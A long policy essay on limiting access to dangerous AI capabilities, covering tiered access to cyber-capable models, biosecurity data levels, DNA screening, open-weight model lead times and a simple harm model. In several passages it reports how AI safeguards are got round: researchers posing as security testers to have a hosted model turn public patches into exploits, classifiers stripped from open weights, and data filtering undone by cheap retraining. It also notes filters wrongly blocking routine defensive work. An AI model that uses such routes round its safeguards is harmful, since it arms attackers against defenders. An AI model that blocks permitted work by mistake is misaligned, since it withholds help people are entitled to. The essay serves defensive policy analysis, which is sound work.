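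The other collection is the record of what members ask. It may be the more dangerous of the two, because a defender's conversations can describe unfixed flaws in an employer's systems. Someone who stole a year of conversations from several hundred security teams would know which systems to attack and how. A government that obtained them could learn which researchers were studying its surveillance software. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes security specialists accepting closer monitoring in return for models without the usual filters.

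Requiring users to identify themselves in exchange for access seems fair for exploit development. The work can do serious harm, relatively few people need it, and most of them already sign contracts and keep records of their targets. If an identified user's exploit turns up in a real break-in, investigators would have somewhere to start, whereas an anonymous account would give them almost nothing.

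Trading privacy for access is a worse deal for routine defensive work. Anthropic says ordinary users need no special access to review code or repair known flaws, but its filters sometimes block such work by mistake. A programmer who joins the programme to avoid these mistakes has to show a passport and give up some confidentiality. Society gains hardly any accountability in return, because the work was never dangerous. Fewer people would face this trade if the filters were more accurate, or if people could prove their identity without linking it to the contents of every conversation.

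Large organisations can avoid some data retention. Those with an exemption for Anthropic's strongest models may use the programme internally without any data being retained, and Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. OpenAI's approval does not include such an exemption, which it handles separately. The exemptions have good commercial reasons, since a bank may be unable to let another company store details of its security weaknesses. But an independent researcher with Defense Access has no such option, even though a bank's 75 testers can do considerably more damage with what their tier allows.

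## Restricting biological data and design tools

The React team published its fix four days after hearing of the flaw. Vaccines take much longer. The most ambitious goal of the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, is to develop a vaccine in 100 days, and that vaccine would then have to reach billions of people. A restriction on biological knowledge may therefore have to last for years to help defenders as much as a restriction of a few weeks can in cybersecurity.

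Biological attackers face obstacles that hackers don't, because they need materials, a laboratory and practical skill. Holtcamp (2012) recalls in *One Study, Two Paths* that the Aum Shinrikyo cult failed with both anthrax and botulinum toxin. A cult in Oregon had more success in 1984 by contaminating salad bars with *Salmonella*, which made 751 people ill and killed nobody. Restricting AI would not prevent such a crude attack.

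Engineering a virus is much harder, but the advocacy group ARI estimates in a leaflet, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026), that about 100,000 people could engineer one capable of causing a pandemic. It warns that AI could greatly increase that number.

The concern extends beyond chatbots to biological AI tools, which learn from genetic sequences and laboratory measurements instead of ordinary text and can predict, for instance, how a mutation will change a protein. Their developers usually publish the weights, so anyone can remove a classifier meant to block dangerous uses. Proposals for restricting these tools therefore focus on their training data and on who may download them.

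### Five levels of data

Biological AI will probably keep depending on large datasets, according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, February 2026) proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels, which sort data by how much it could help an AI system learn dangerous abilities. Each level adds controls to those of the levels below it. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) presented the idea in *Science* the same month.

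| Level | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open to anyone |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Managed access, with records of use and limits on bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as which species a virus can infect, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Proof of identity and a physical login key |
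| BDL-3 | Data on how human viruses spread, cause illness, and resist immunity or medicines | Approval of the intended use, and work inside a secure system |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants that are more dangerous than known natural ones, from families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance and the strictest monitoring |

The secure system is a trusted research environment, in which scientists send their code to the data and take away only results that someone has checked. Health researchers in England already use one, OpenSAFELY, to study patients' records. Training a large AI model inside such a system would require far more computing power than those studies do, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared system.

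They would also create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, which would apply to private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Researchers would classify their data before collecting it, get a decision by a guaranteed deadline and be able to appeal to an independent body. The deadline and right of appeal address a real grievance, because the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide, and their decisions are very hard to appeal.

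The definitions need more work. Bloomfield and colleagues say existing American rules are too vague because they ask scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious. Yet their own levels cover data "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system certain things. They acknowledge that the Board would have to replace this phrase with lists of virus families, types of data and quantities.

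The scheme covers only new data. Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, argues that removing public data would probably be futile and could harm health systems that rely on it. Most of the data needed for future models doesn't exist yet, so it can still be controlled.

### What happens when developers leave viruses out

Two well-known models provided the early evidence. The training data for the published version of ESM3, which designs proteins, excluded many viral proteins. The training data for Evo 2, which learns from whole genomes, excluded viruses that infect organisms with complex cells, including humans. Both models did poorly on tasks involving the missing viruses. But nobody had trained an otherwise identical Evo 2 on the complete data, so it was unclear how much of its weakness came from the omission.

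Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with a smaller kind of protein model, ESM-2, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. In one test, each model ranked mutations by their effects, and the researchers scored how well the ranking agreed with laboratory measurements (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none). On viral proteins, the largest model trained on the full data scored 0.196 higher than the smallest, but the gain was only 0.071 when viruses were left out. On other proteins, the gain was about 0.23 either way. Leaving out viruses therefore selectively reduced performance on viral proteins, and the effect grew with model size.

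Most of the average loss, however, came from one family, the retroviruses. For several others, the loss was negligible or too uncertain to judge.

Leaving data out was also cheap to undo. Maiwald and colleagues continued training the models on the missing proteins and recovered nearly all the lost ability for less than $80 of computing time, even with the largest model. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) had already concluded in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, based on tests on Evo 2, that leaving data out is not a durable safeguard by itself. Bengio and colleagues may still be right that it resists retraining ten times better than later defences do, but undoing those defences costs so little that ten times as much is still a small amount.

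These results weaken the case for relying on developers to filter public data, but strengthen the case for controlling new data. Retraining was easy because anyone can download the missing proteins. Maiwald and colleagues found that a model generally needed data from a particular virus family to perform well on that family, and Wei and colleagues found that retraining on some viruses helped less with more distant relatives. Someone without the data would therefore find it harder to restore a model's abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that this could change if models learn to predict a virus's behaviour from its sequence alone, since sequences are plentiful.

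None of these experiments measured anyone's ability to cause harm. Maiwald and colleagues also trained each version only once, and they used ESM-2, which is weaker on viruses than some other models. They mention another technique, which concentrates dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model so that the developer can remove that part before release but give trusted users the complete version. The technique resembles the modular design Wybitul sketched, and researchers have since tried it on language models with up to 5 billion parameters.

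### Who may use the tools

At present, each developer mostly decides alone what to restrict. The public website for AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, blocks predictions for certain viral proteins. *Protein Set Transformer*, a model trained on viruses, was released openly after its developers judged the risk low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect humans. That may well have been the right decision, but another team with a similar model might have decided differently.

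*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a January report for NTI, proposes a common approach. It sorts tools into four risk levels and sets stricter requirements for people who want to download a model than for those who use it through a hosted service.

| Risk level | Example | Who may download it | Who may use it as a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Very low | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
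| 2. Low | Learns from sequences across many forms of life, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable people with a legitimate affiliation | Anyone |
| 3. Medium | Designs variants of a virus used in gene therapy | The same people, if they have a reason to use it | Identifiable people with a legitimate affiliation |
| 4. High | Learns from dangerous pathogens' genomes and new experiments on their variants | The same people, if a specific project requires it | The same people, if they have a reason to use it |

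An institutional email address might be enough at the second level. At the third, the developer could hold a video call and look for publications, and at the fourth it could ask for grant documents or contact a colleague who knows the project. Unlike a passport, checking the project gives some evidence of purpose.

Hosting a tool lowers the requirements by one level, because the host can watch for unusual requests and keep the safeguards in place. Hosting can also widen access, since a scientist with a laptop can use a model that would otherwise need expensive hardware and a programmer.

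The framework is weakest where it allows downloads. A licence can forbid a laboratory to pass on a high-risk model, but it won't prevent theft. Carter and Butchello suggest protected systems that prevent copying, and the fourth level should probably require them. The second level may also be too relaxed. A broad model with little dangerous ability could become more dangerous if someone retrained it on the right data, so its risk depends partly on what data is available.

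### Programmes for epidemic defence

CEPI is applying tiered access to its Pandemic Preparedness Engine, an AI platform meant to speed up vaccine development, from detecting a new pathogen to applying for regulatory approval. Carter and Olsen explain in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine* that users will face stricter checks for riskier tools and data. The same system will protect patients' records and companies' secrets. CEPI also plans to leave datasets with their owners and have an AI agent monitor the platform for signs of danger. Technical development has just begun, so nobody yet knows how well these measures work.

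OpenAI has two routes for biologists. One is its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which gives selected institutions more detailed answers on dual-use topics but still blocks help with weapons. OpenAI considers each institution's safety and security controls and its intended work. It admits that its ordinary safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". But only organisations that already have a service agreement with the company can apply, which excludes biologists working alone and many small laboratories.

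The other route is for people building defences. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, from May 2026, announced sponsored access to GPT‑Rosalind, a model for life science research, for vetted developers of tools such as early-warning systems. Universities, non-profits and companies anywhere in the world may apply. OpenAI also extended access to selected US government and allied partners, and to CEPI. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers the model free, so poor institutions that pass the vetting can afford to use it. This is closer to what IAPS means by differential access than loosening a safeguard is, because it gives defenders help they might not otherwise seek.

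### Screening orders for DNA

The main control on materials is screening by companies that make DNA to order. They can compare each sequence with those of known pathogens and check who the customer is.

Screening of synthetic nucleic acid orders in the United States has been voluntary for most of its history. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces official guidance back to 2010. The ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* went further by requiring scientists with federal life science funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to the White House that it was still unclear whether a new framework existed. Legis1 (2026) reported in July that Congress's researchers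 could not find out either.

Many companies screen anyway, and an industry consortium has a common procedure, but a careful attacker will look for a supplier that doesn't.

A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would require screening of orders and customers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* adds that the bill would cover every supplier selling to American customers and would have testers try to get past the checks. Such tests matter because AI can redesign a dangerous protein so that its sequence no longer resembles the original. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, one of the first participants in OpenAI's biodefence programme, is working on screening based on what a sequence would do.

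A screening law would burden honest scientists only modestly, since they already give suppliers their names and addresses, and it would reduce the damage when other restrictions fail. Elaborate controls on AI models are hard to justify while screening remains voluntary.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011, scientists and officials tried to arrange selective access to dangerous biological knowledge, but gave up within months. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for flu in people. H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, although mild cases may have gone uncounted. It rarely spread between people, and the teams wanted to learn whether it could evolve to do so more easily. They submitted their results to *Science* and *Nature*.

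In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, unanimously recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the NIH's assurance that the government was working on secure access for people with "a legitimate need". The journals agreed in principle, but *Science* insisted on a written plan for getting the details to responsible scientists who asked for them.

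No such plan appeared. Twenty-two experts met at the World Health Organization (WHO) in February 2012 and all agreed that nobody could set up a sharing system quickly. CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reports that all but two then favoured publishing everything after a delay. One of the two, the board's chair Paul Keim, later told CIDRAP that he had wanted the shortened papers out quickly because they could have persuaded governments to prepare better for flu.

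The board reversed its advice on 30 March, a little over three months after announcing it. It voted unanimously for one revised paper and 12 to 6 for the other (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). New information had made the research look less dangerous. Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that there was also no good international way to pass on the details, and "no agency was willing to take it on". Both papers had appeared in full by June.

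Nobody actually tried selective access, so the episode provides little evidence about whether it can keep a secret. It does show how badly an improvised scheme can go. The board had no legal power over the journals, and the United States could not classify research done abroad. The manuscripts were already finished, and Fouchier had announced the result at a conference. Anyone who wants to share dangerous findings selectively needs staff, rules and money in place beforehand, which is a good argument for classifying data before scientists collect it.

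Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, asked at the time for a mechanism to be ready for the next case. One was in place for a recent study in the same journal, in which Microsoft tested whether AI-designed sequences could get past DNA screening. Some of the data might have helped people evade the checks, so Microsoft and IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, arranged tiered access to it, Carter and Butchello report. This was a smaller task than sharing the recipe for a contagious virus.

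### Openness and unequal institutions

Many journals and funders require open release so that scientists can repeat each other's work. Carter and Butchello would count peer review and replication as legitimate reasons for access, and Bloomfield and colleagues would leave most data unrestricted. These proposals work reasonably well for an established laboratory that wants to check a result, but they help less with unplanned research. A student who might have noticed something odd in an open dataset has no project to describe in an application for access.

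Another difficulty is that restricting a model could hurt its developers' careers. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by an academic who sits on promotion committees, points out that it took years to persuade such committees to value open software, and that most committees still wouldn't give similar credit for a restricted release. Hosting a model also costs money long after the grant has ended. Funders could pay for hosting, as NTI recommends, but changing what universities reward will take longer.

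Restricting data can make a model's dangers harder to assess. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that outsiders can't easily tell what a model might do if they can't see its training data. Independent evaluators would therefore need access to that data too.

Delays during an outbreak can lead to deaths. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the five levels would have worked early in that pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant and continuing outbreak. This is the right exception, but in the first week nobody may know whether an outbreak is significant. It would be safer to lift the restrictions automatically when a health authority reports human cases of a new virus, and let officials restore them if the alarm proves false.

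Researchers in poorer countries have a further complaint, that restriction could deny them results they need. Medical Xpress (2011) reported fears that scientists in Asia, where H5N1 was a pressing danger, would be unable to get the details. The WHO worried about a months-old agreement under which countries share flu viruses and receive some of the benefits of research on them. A country that sends samples abroad and is refused the results has less reason to send more, so restriction could leave everyone with less warning of a pandemic.

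Carter and Butchello concede that tests of legitimacy often disadvantage researchers at newer or poorer institutions, particularly in the Global South. They suggest flexible criteria and human reviewers. Hosted tools would also help, though some foreign scientists might not trust a service run by the US government. Participants at a CEPI and WHO workshop in Nairobi in March 2026 wanted decisions about trusted users to take account of local circumstances, under governance that represents the people affected.

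Letting reviewers make allowances for unfamiliar laboratories is hard to combine with the clear, objective criteria that CEPI also wants, because reviewers could use the same discretion to favour their friends. Publishing several ways to qualify could reconcile the two, with an endorsement from a national health ministry counting as much as a list of publications. However, a ministry might refuse to endorse a scientist who had criticised its handling of the last epidemic.

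## How long restrictions last and whether defenders use the time

In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the research group Epoch AI estimated the lead time for cyber capabilities at between four and seven months. During roughly that period, the organisations in Project Glasswing used Claude Mythos Preview to find software flaws much faster than people could repair them. Attacks then rose in the autumn, though it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from newly available open-weight models.

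### Measuring the lead

Researchers estimate lead time by giving open-weight and closed models the same tasks, matching an open model with a closed one that performs about as well, and comparing their release dates.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The 4 to 7 month estimate comes from two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short problems, such as working out what a program does without seeing its source code. The easiest suited a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest suited a specialist with over ten years' experience. On these, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Zhipu AI released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The other test was The Last Ones,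 a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

AISI gives the network result less weight because it has few simulated networks, and a model that stalls on one may either lack hacking skill or have lost track of a long task. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. If anything, the true gap was closer to four months than seven.

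Epoch AI combines many cyber tests, most of which measure exploit writing, into a single index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind Barry's figure of six to seven months. In October the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, above March's GPT-5.4 (157) and below two models from April, GPT-5.5 (162) and Claude Mythos Preview (165). Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

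Epoch AI measured the lag back from October, when it made the comparison, while AISI measures it from the open model's release. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so by AISI's method it was four or five months behind. A defender who wants to know how far ahead the best closed models are today needs Epoch AI's figure, while a developer deciding whether to withhold a capability needs the interval between releases.

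In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, with Mythos 5, the restricted model that Anthropic released in June. AISI tested both on three new simulated networks with better security than The Last Ones. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the results.

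| Network | What the model faces | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Starts inside a small company network with antivirus software on every machine | Finished 3 of 10 attempts; average step 20 of 23 | Finished 2 of 10; average step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Starts outside with no password; machines are up to date, but one website has a deliberate flaw | Finished 1 of 10 | Finished none; best attempt reached step 21 |
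| Zero Energy | No planted way in, and no known flaws | Finished none of 12 | Finished none of 12 |

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, five months after Mythos 5 appeared. That gap was still within the range AISI had found in July. AISI had to turn off Mythos 5's safeguards for the comparison, but the released version of Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing.

Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models. A model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Kimi K3.1 Pro's twelve failures on Zero Energy are compatible with a success rate of up to about 22%, so it might occasionally succeed there too. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42. If failed attempts cost the same, an attacker would still spend only around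 $140 for each success on the first network.

The networks were also easier than many real ones. Nobody was defending them, the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms, and two of the three had a planted route to the end. AISI didn't test exploit writing this time. A company with a security team watching its network might stop an attack that succeeds in the test. A dentist's office probably has nobody watching, so the simulation may be fairly realistic for it.

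These results also show that Project Glasswing gave the selected defenders a head start of roughly four and a half to seven months before attackers could download a similar model. Anthropic announced the project on 7 April and in June predicted that many other companies would have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months. By late September Fasano and colleagues had concluded from GLM-5.3 that comparable models had "now arrived". GLM-5.3 was still slightly weaker than Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index, but by November Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos 5, Mythos Preview's somewhat stronger successor, on AISI's networks.

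### What could change the lead

The lead depends on which ability one measures. In July AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, in April, so measured by first success, open models were less than four months behind. But on average Kimi K3 reached only step 17 of 32, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never managed to run code of its choosing, while the best models did so on 20.

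A one-in-ten success rate is enough for a criminal who can try a thousand companies and doesn't care which of them pays, but it is much less useful to a spy who needs to enter one ministry unnoticed. By July the delay for criminals was nearly over, while spies may have had to wait longer.

The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's classifiers may explain Kimi K3's weakness at writing exploits. Developers can improve a model cheaply by distillation, which means training it on a stronger model's answers. The classifiers block advanced requests for attacks, so anyone distilling Claude would collect few answers of that kind. If this is right, refusing dangerous requests both stops individual attackers and lengthens the lead. The hypothesis fits the July results, but no one has confirmed that Moonshot distilled these skills from Claude, or that it tried and failed. The December results don't settle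 the question either, because they covered attacks on networks, not exploit writing alone.

Computing power also favours the closed models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, where the strongest open-weight models come from. A worsening chip shortage could slow the development of those Chinese models. But the closed models' lead could end suddenly if one were stolen or if an American developer decided to publish its model.

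A second closed model matters less. In May, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) warned that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected, because GPT‑5.5 had finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview. But OpenAI could still refuse requests and suspend accounts, so there was now a second company that attackers could try to deceive and defenders could ask for access.

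The drop from 6–10 months to 4–7 may not be a trend. Each of AISI's estimates depends on a handful of models, and open models are not catching up in every area. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an estimated gap of about three months from October 2025, and *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average since January at four. A planner should probably assume a gap of around five months for the next cyber capability and prepare for three.

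That planner also has to consider how capable open-weight models will become. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models finished Zero Energy in every completed run, so the best closed models can already break into a simulated network with no known weaknesses. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open-weight models to reach that general level in 2027.

### What the defenders found

Anthropic reported that, by 22 May, it and about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reports that Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical, and that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. That was over ten times as many as an earlier Anthropic model had found in a previous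 version. The May total covers only serious flaws, so it may not be comparable with the July figure of 129,000 from Claims Journal.

It is less clear how many of these discoveries required a restricted model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 major organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with the arrival of Mythos Preview, but also with up to $100 million in free use of the model. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for as much searching.

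The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program that is among the most thoroughly checked in the world, had already scanned its code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was notably better at finding problems than the earlier tools. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, flatly denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models.

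That denial is defensible for finding flaws but not for exploiting them. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend on tests that mostly measure exploit writing, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. A model that can exploit a flaw can also prove it is real, so people have fewer false alarms to investigate.

Anthropic therefore both withheld a model that was unusually good at writing exploits and paid for a large search for flaws. The search could have used weaker, publicly available models, so some of Glasswing's success is evidence for subsidising defenders rather than for restricting models.

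### Why repair is slower than discovery

Repairs were slow as of May. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* reports that reviewers had confirmed 1,094 flaws as high or critical, and that only 97 had a patch. That is about 9% after 45 days. At the same pace, the other 997 would have taken 15 more months, or about three times as long as the lead. The pace presumably rose, since maintainers can't start on a flaw until someone has checked it and told them, but projects that already have trouble with a few urgent reports will have more trouble as the number grows.

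Schneier on Security called the low number of repairs "weird" and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. Withholding the details of an unrepaired flaw is sensible, because attackers would read them. But Anthropic could publish how many flaws of each severity remain open, and for how long, without helping attackers. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether defenders used the head start to repair flaws or only to list them.

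A scanner can check a thousand projects at once. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which it estimated were high or critical in severity. For each possible flaw, a person has to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is and contact the right maintainer. The maintainer writes a repair, checks that it doesn't break anything else and releases it, and then every user has to install it. AI can help with several of these steps, but many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and no one can make them answer faster. Suppose a project receives 100 valid reports a month and can repair 20. If a better scanner doubles the reports to 200 and the project still repairs 20, the backlog grows by 180 a month instead of 80.

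Owners who control their own code do much better at fixing flaws. Mozilla fixed all 271 of the Firefox flaws it reported. CyberScoop also notes that users of Claude Security, a scanning product that ran on the publicly available Claude Opus 4.8, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, presumably largely because they were working on their own software. In June Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them, and that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need advanced cyber tools. Repairs by Project Glasswing's roughly 200 members reach far beyond the membership, but outside users such as water companies still have to install them.

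A security fix can at first increase the danger, because an attacker may turn it into an exploit before users receive the update, as the tests of Mythos Preview on Firefox showed. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 did the same with all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Experiments and building a realistic test environment cost over $100,000 beforehand. For the latest versions, GLM-5.3 also needed a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since repaired. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after roughly another $100,000.

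The researchers posed as security testers and otherwise behaved as an attacker would, and no company that hosted GLM-5.3 stopped them. They advise developers to keep a repair private until they can ship it, to release updates faster, and to avoid publishing several repairs together if an attacker could combine the flaws. Developers can do all this without a stronger model or vetted users. The ability to turn repairs into exploits also affects how defenders should use a head start. While only a few trusted organisations have that ability, publishing a repair early carries little risk. Once an open-weight model has it, every flaw in the backlog that a maintainer fixes starts a race between attackers and people installing the update.

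### The attacks of autumn 2026

In late October, people began to use the name "Black October" after a run of critical flaws became known in widely used software. Lambert mentioned one in GitLab, a service where programmers store and share code, and another known as PHP2Shell, while reconsidering an earlier view that an open Mythos would have been tolerable. The Wall Street Journal reported that the people who respond to break-ins were under strain. Lambert thought this looked like the system working, since more people were coming in to make repairs.

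On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes attackers who combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones. The NCSC considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* lists two similar reports from the same month. Google described attackers using teams of AI agents and stolen passwords for AI services, and the security company CrowdStrike said a group linked to China had used AI agents to target more than 200 organisations.

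There is good evidence that attackers were using AI and that investigators saw more of it than before. It is much less certain that the release of open-weight models caused the rise. The timing fits, since GLM-5.3 came out in August and the NCSC dates the increase from September, but several other things were happening in the same weeks.

For one thing, defenders were disclosing more flaws. A disclosure often means that somebody found a flaw and reported it properly, and is not itself an attack. Major organisations' disclosures of serious flaws had been climbing since April, before anyone could download a model like GLM-5.3. Part of Black October may therefore have been defenders' discoveries becoming public after the usual delay. The published repairs would also have given attackers new material.

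Some attackers also had resold or stolen access to closed models and didn't need an open one. Investigators who have just read about AI-assisted attacks will look for signs of AI, so they will find some they would previously have missed. Kimi K3.1 Pro can be ruled out for Black October, at least as a downloaded model, because Moonshot didn't publish its weights until November.

Ordinary crime also continued. In the first days of December, The Record carried headlines about a suspected ransomware attack that made a Paris clinic cancel nearly 150 operations, attacks that took the insurer Munich Re offline, and a break-in at Australia's postal service that affected 5 million people. The only headline that attributed an incident to AI was about the American Bar Association, whose website had been down for ten days. Counting every such incident after August as the result of open models would overestimate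 their effect, though including only those where the victim mentions AI would probably underestimate it.

Each possible cause calls for a different response. If attackers were using GLM-5.3, the lead had run out and further refusals by closed models would have done little to stop them. If they were using resold accounts, the screening had failed, and developers should watch accounts more closely. If they were exploiting published repairs, the updates were too slow. Investigators could help distinguish these causes by publishing, for a sample of attacks, which model the attacker used and whether a repair was already available. If attacks rose mainly on flaws that GLM-5.3 can exploit and older open models can't, that would be strong evidence against open release.

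The autumn's attacks don't yet show that society has fallen into chaos, since that depends on how many systems attackers entered and how many their owners restored. But the NCSC found attackers using open models of this strength, which weakens the claim that such models make no difference. If good practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks, many victims could have protected themselves without access to Mythos.

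### What a few months are worth

A simple model with invented figures shows how total harm depends on the length of a restriction and the work of defenders. Suppose a new capability would cause 10 units of harm a month for 24 months if nobody responded. Defenders start work at once, and after six months their repairs halve the monthly harm. With open release, the total harm is 6 × 10 + 18 × 5 = 150 units.

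Now suppose the developer restricts the capability for six months and this stops 80% of the misuse. Harm is 2 a month until the restriction ends and 5 a month afterwards, for a total of 102. The table compares this with some less favourable cases.

| Policy | Months 1–6 | Months 7–24 | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Six-month restriction | 12 | 90 | 102 |
| Three-month restriction | 36 | 90 | 126 |
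| Six-month restriction, but defenders start only when it ends | 12 | 120 | 132 |
| Six-month restriction that shuts out many defenders, so harm later falls by only a quarter | 12 | 135 | 147 |

If the restriction lasts L months, up to six, and defenders eventually reduce harm by a fraction q, the total is

H = 60 − 8L + 180(1 − q)

Each month of restriction saves 8 units, and each percentage point drop in q cancels 1.8 units of that saving. A six-month restriction saves 48 units, so it becomes worse than open release if shutting out defenders lowers q from 50% to below about 23%. The threshold is about 28% for a five-month restriction, which is about as long as Mythos 5's lead, and about 37% for a three-month one. The shorter the lead, the fewer defenders a developer can exclude before restriction becomes worse than open release.

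Raising q from 50% to about 77% would save as much as the entire six-month restriction, without refusing anyone. Giving maintainers money and staff might achieve part of that, whether or not the model was restricted.

The model leaves out a lot. Real harm comes in bursts, and a steady monthly rate would not describe it if one leak could cause a pandemic. A restricted AI model might also help the selected defenders finish in four months instead of six, and the next AI model will arrive before the 24 months are over.

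Nobody has measured q for a real restriction. In the spring of 2026, excluding defenders probably did only modest harm, because those outside Project Glasswing could still scan their code with public models and received the members' repairs in ordinary updates. It did more harm to defenders who needed help that the public models refused. Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system which stops one attack can then stop millions. A critic quoted in the same article replies that a hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

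Both could be right at different times. During the lead, the hospital's slowness is a reason to delay the gang's access. Once the gang can download an equivalent model, refusing the hospital's security staff saves almost none of the 8 units a month and keeps lowering q. A developer that restricts a capability should therefore decide in advance which result from an open-weight model will end the restriction, and test for it every month.

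## Who decides who gets access, and what limits them

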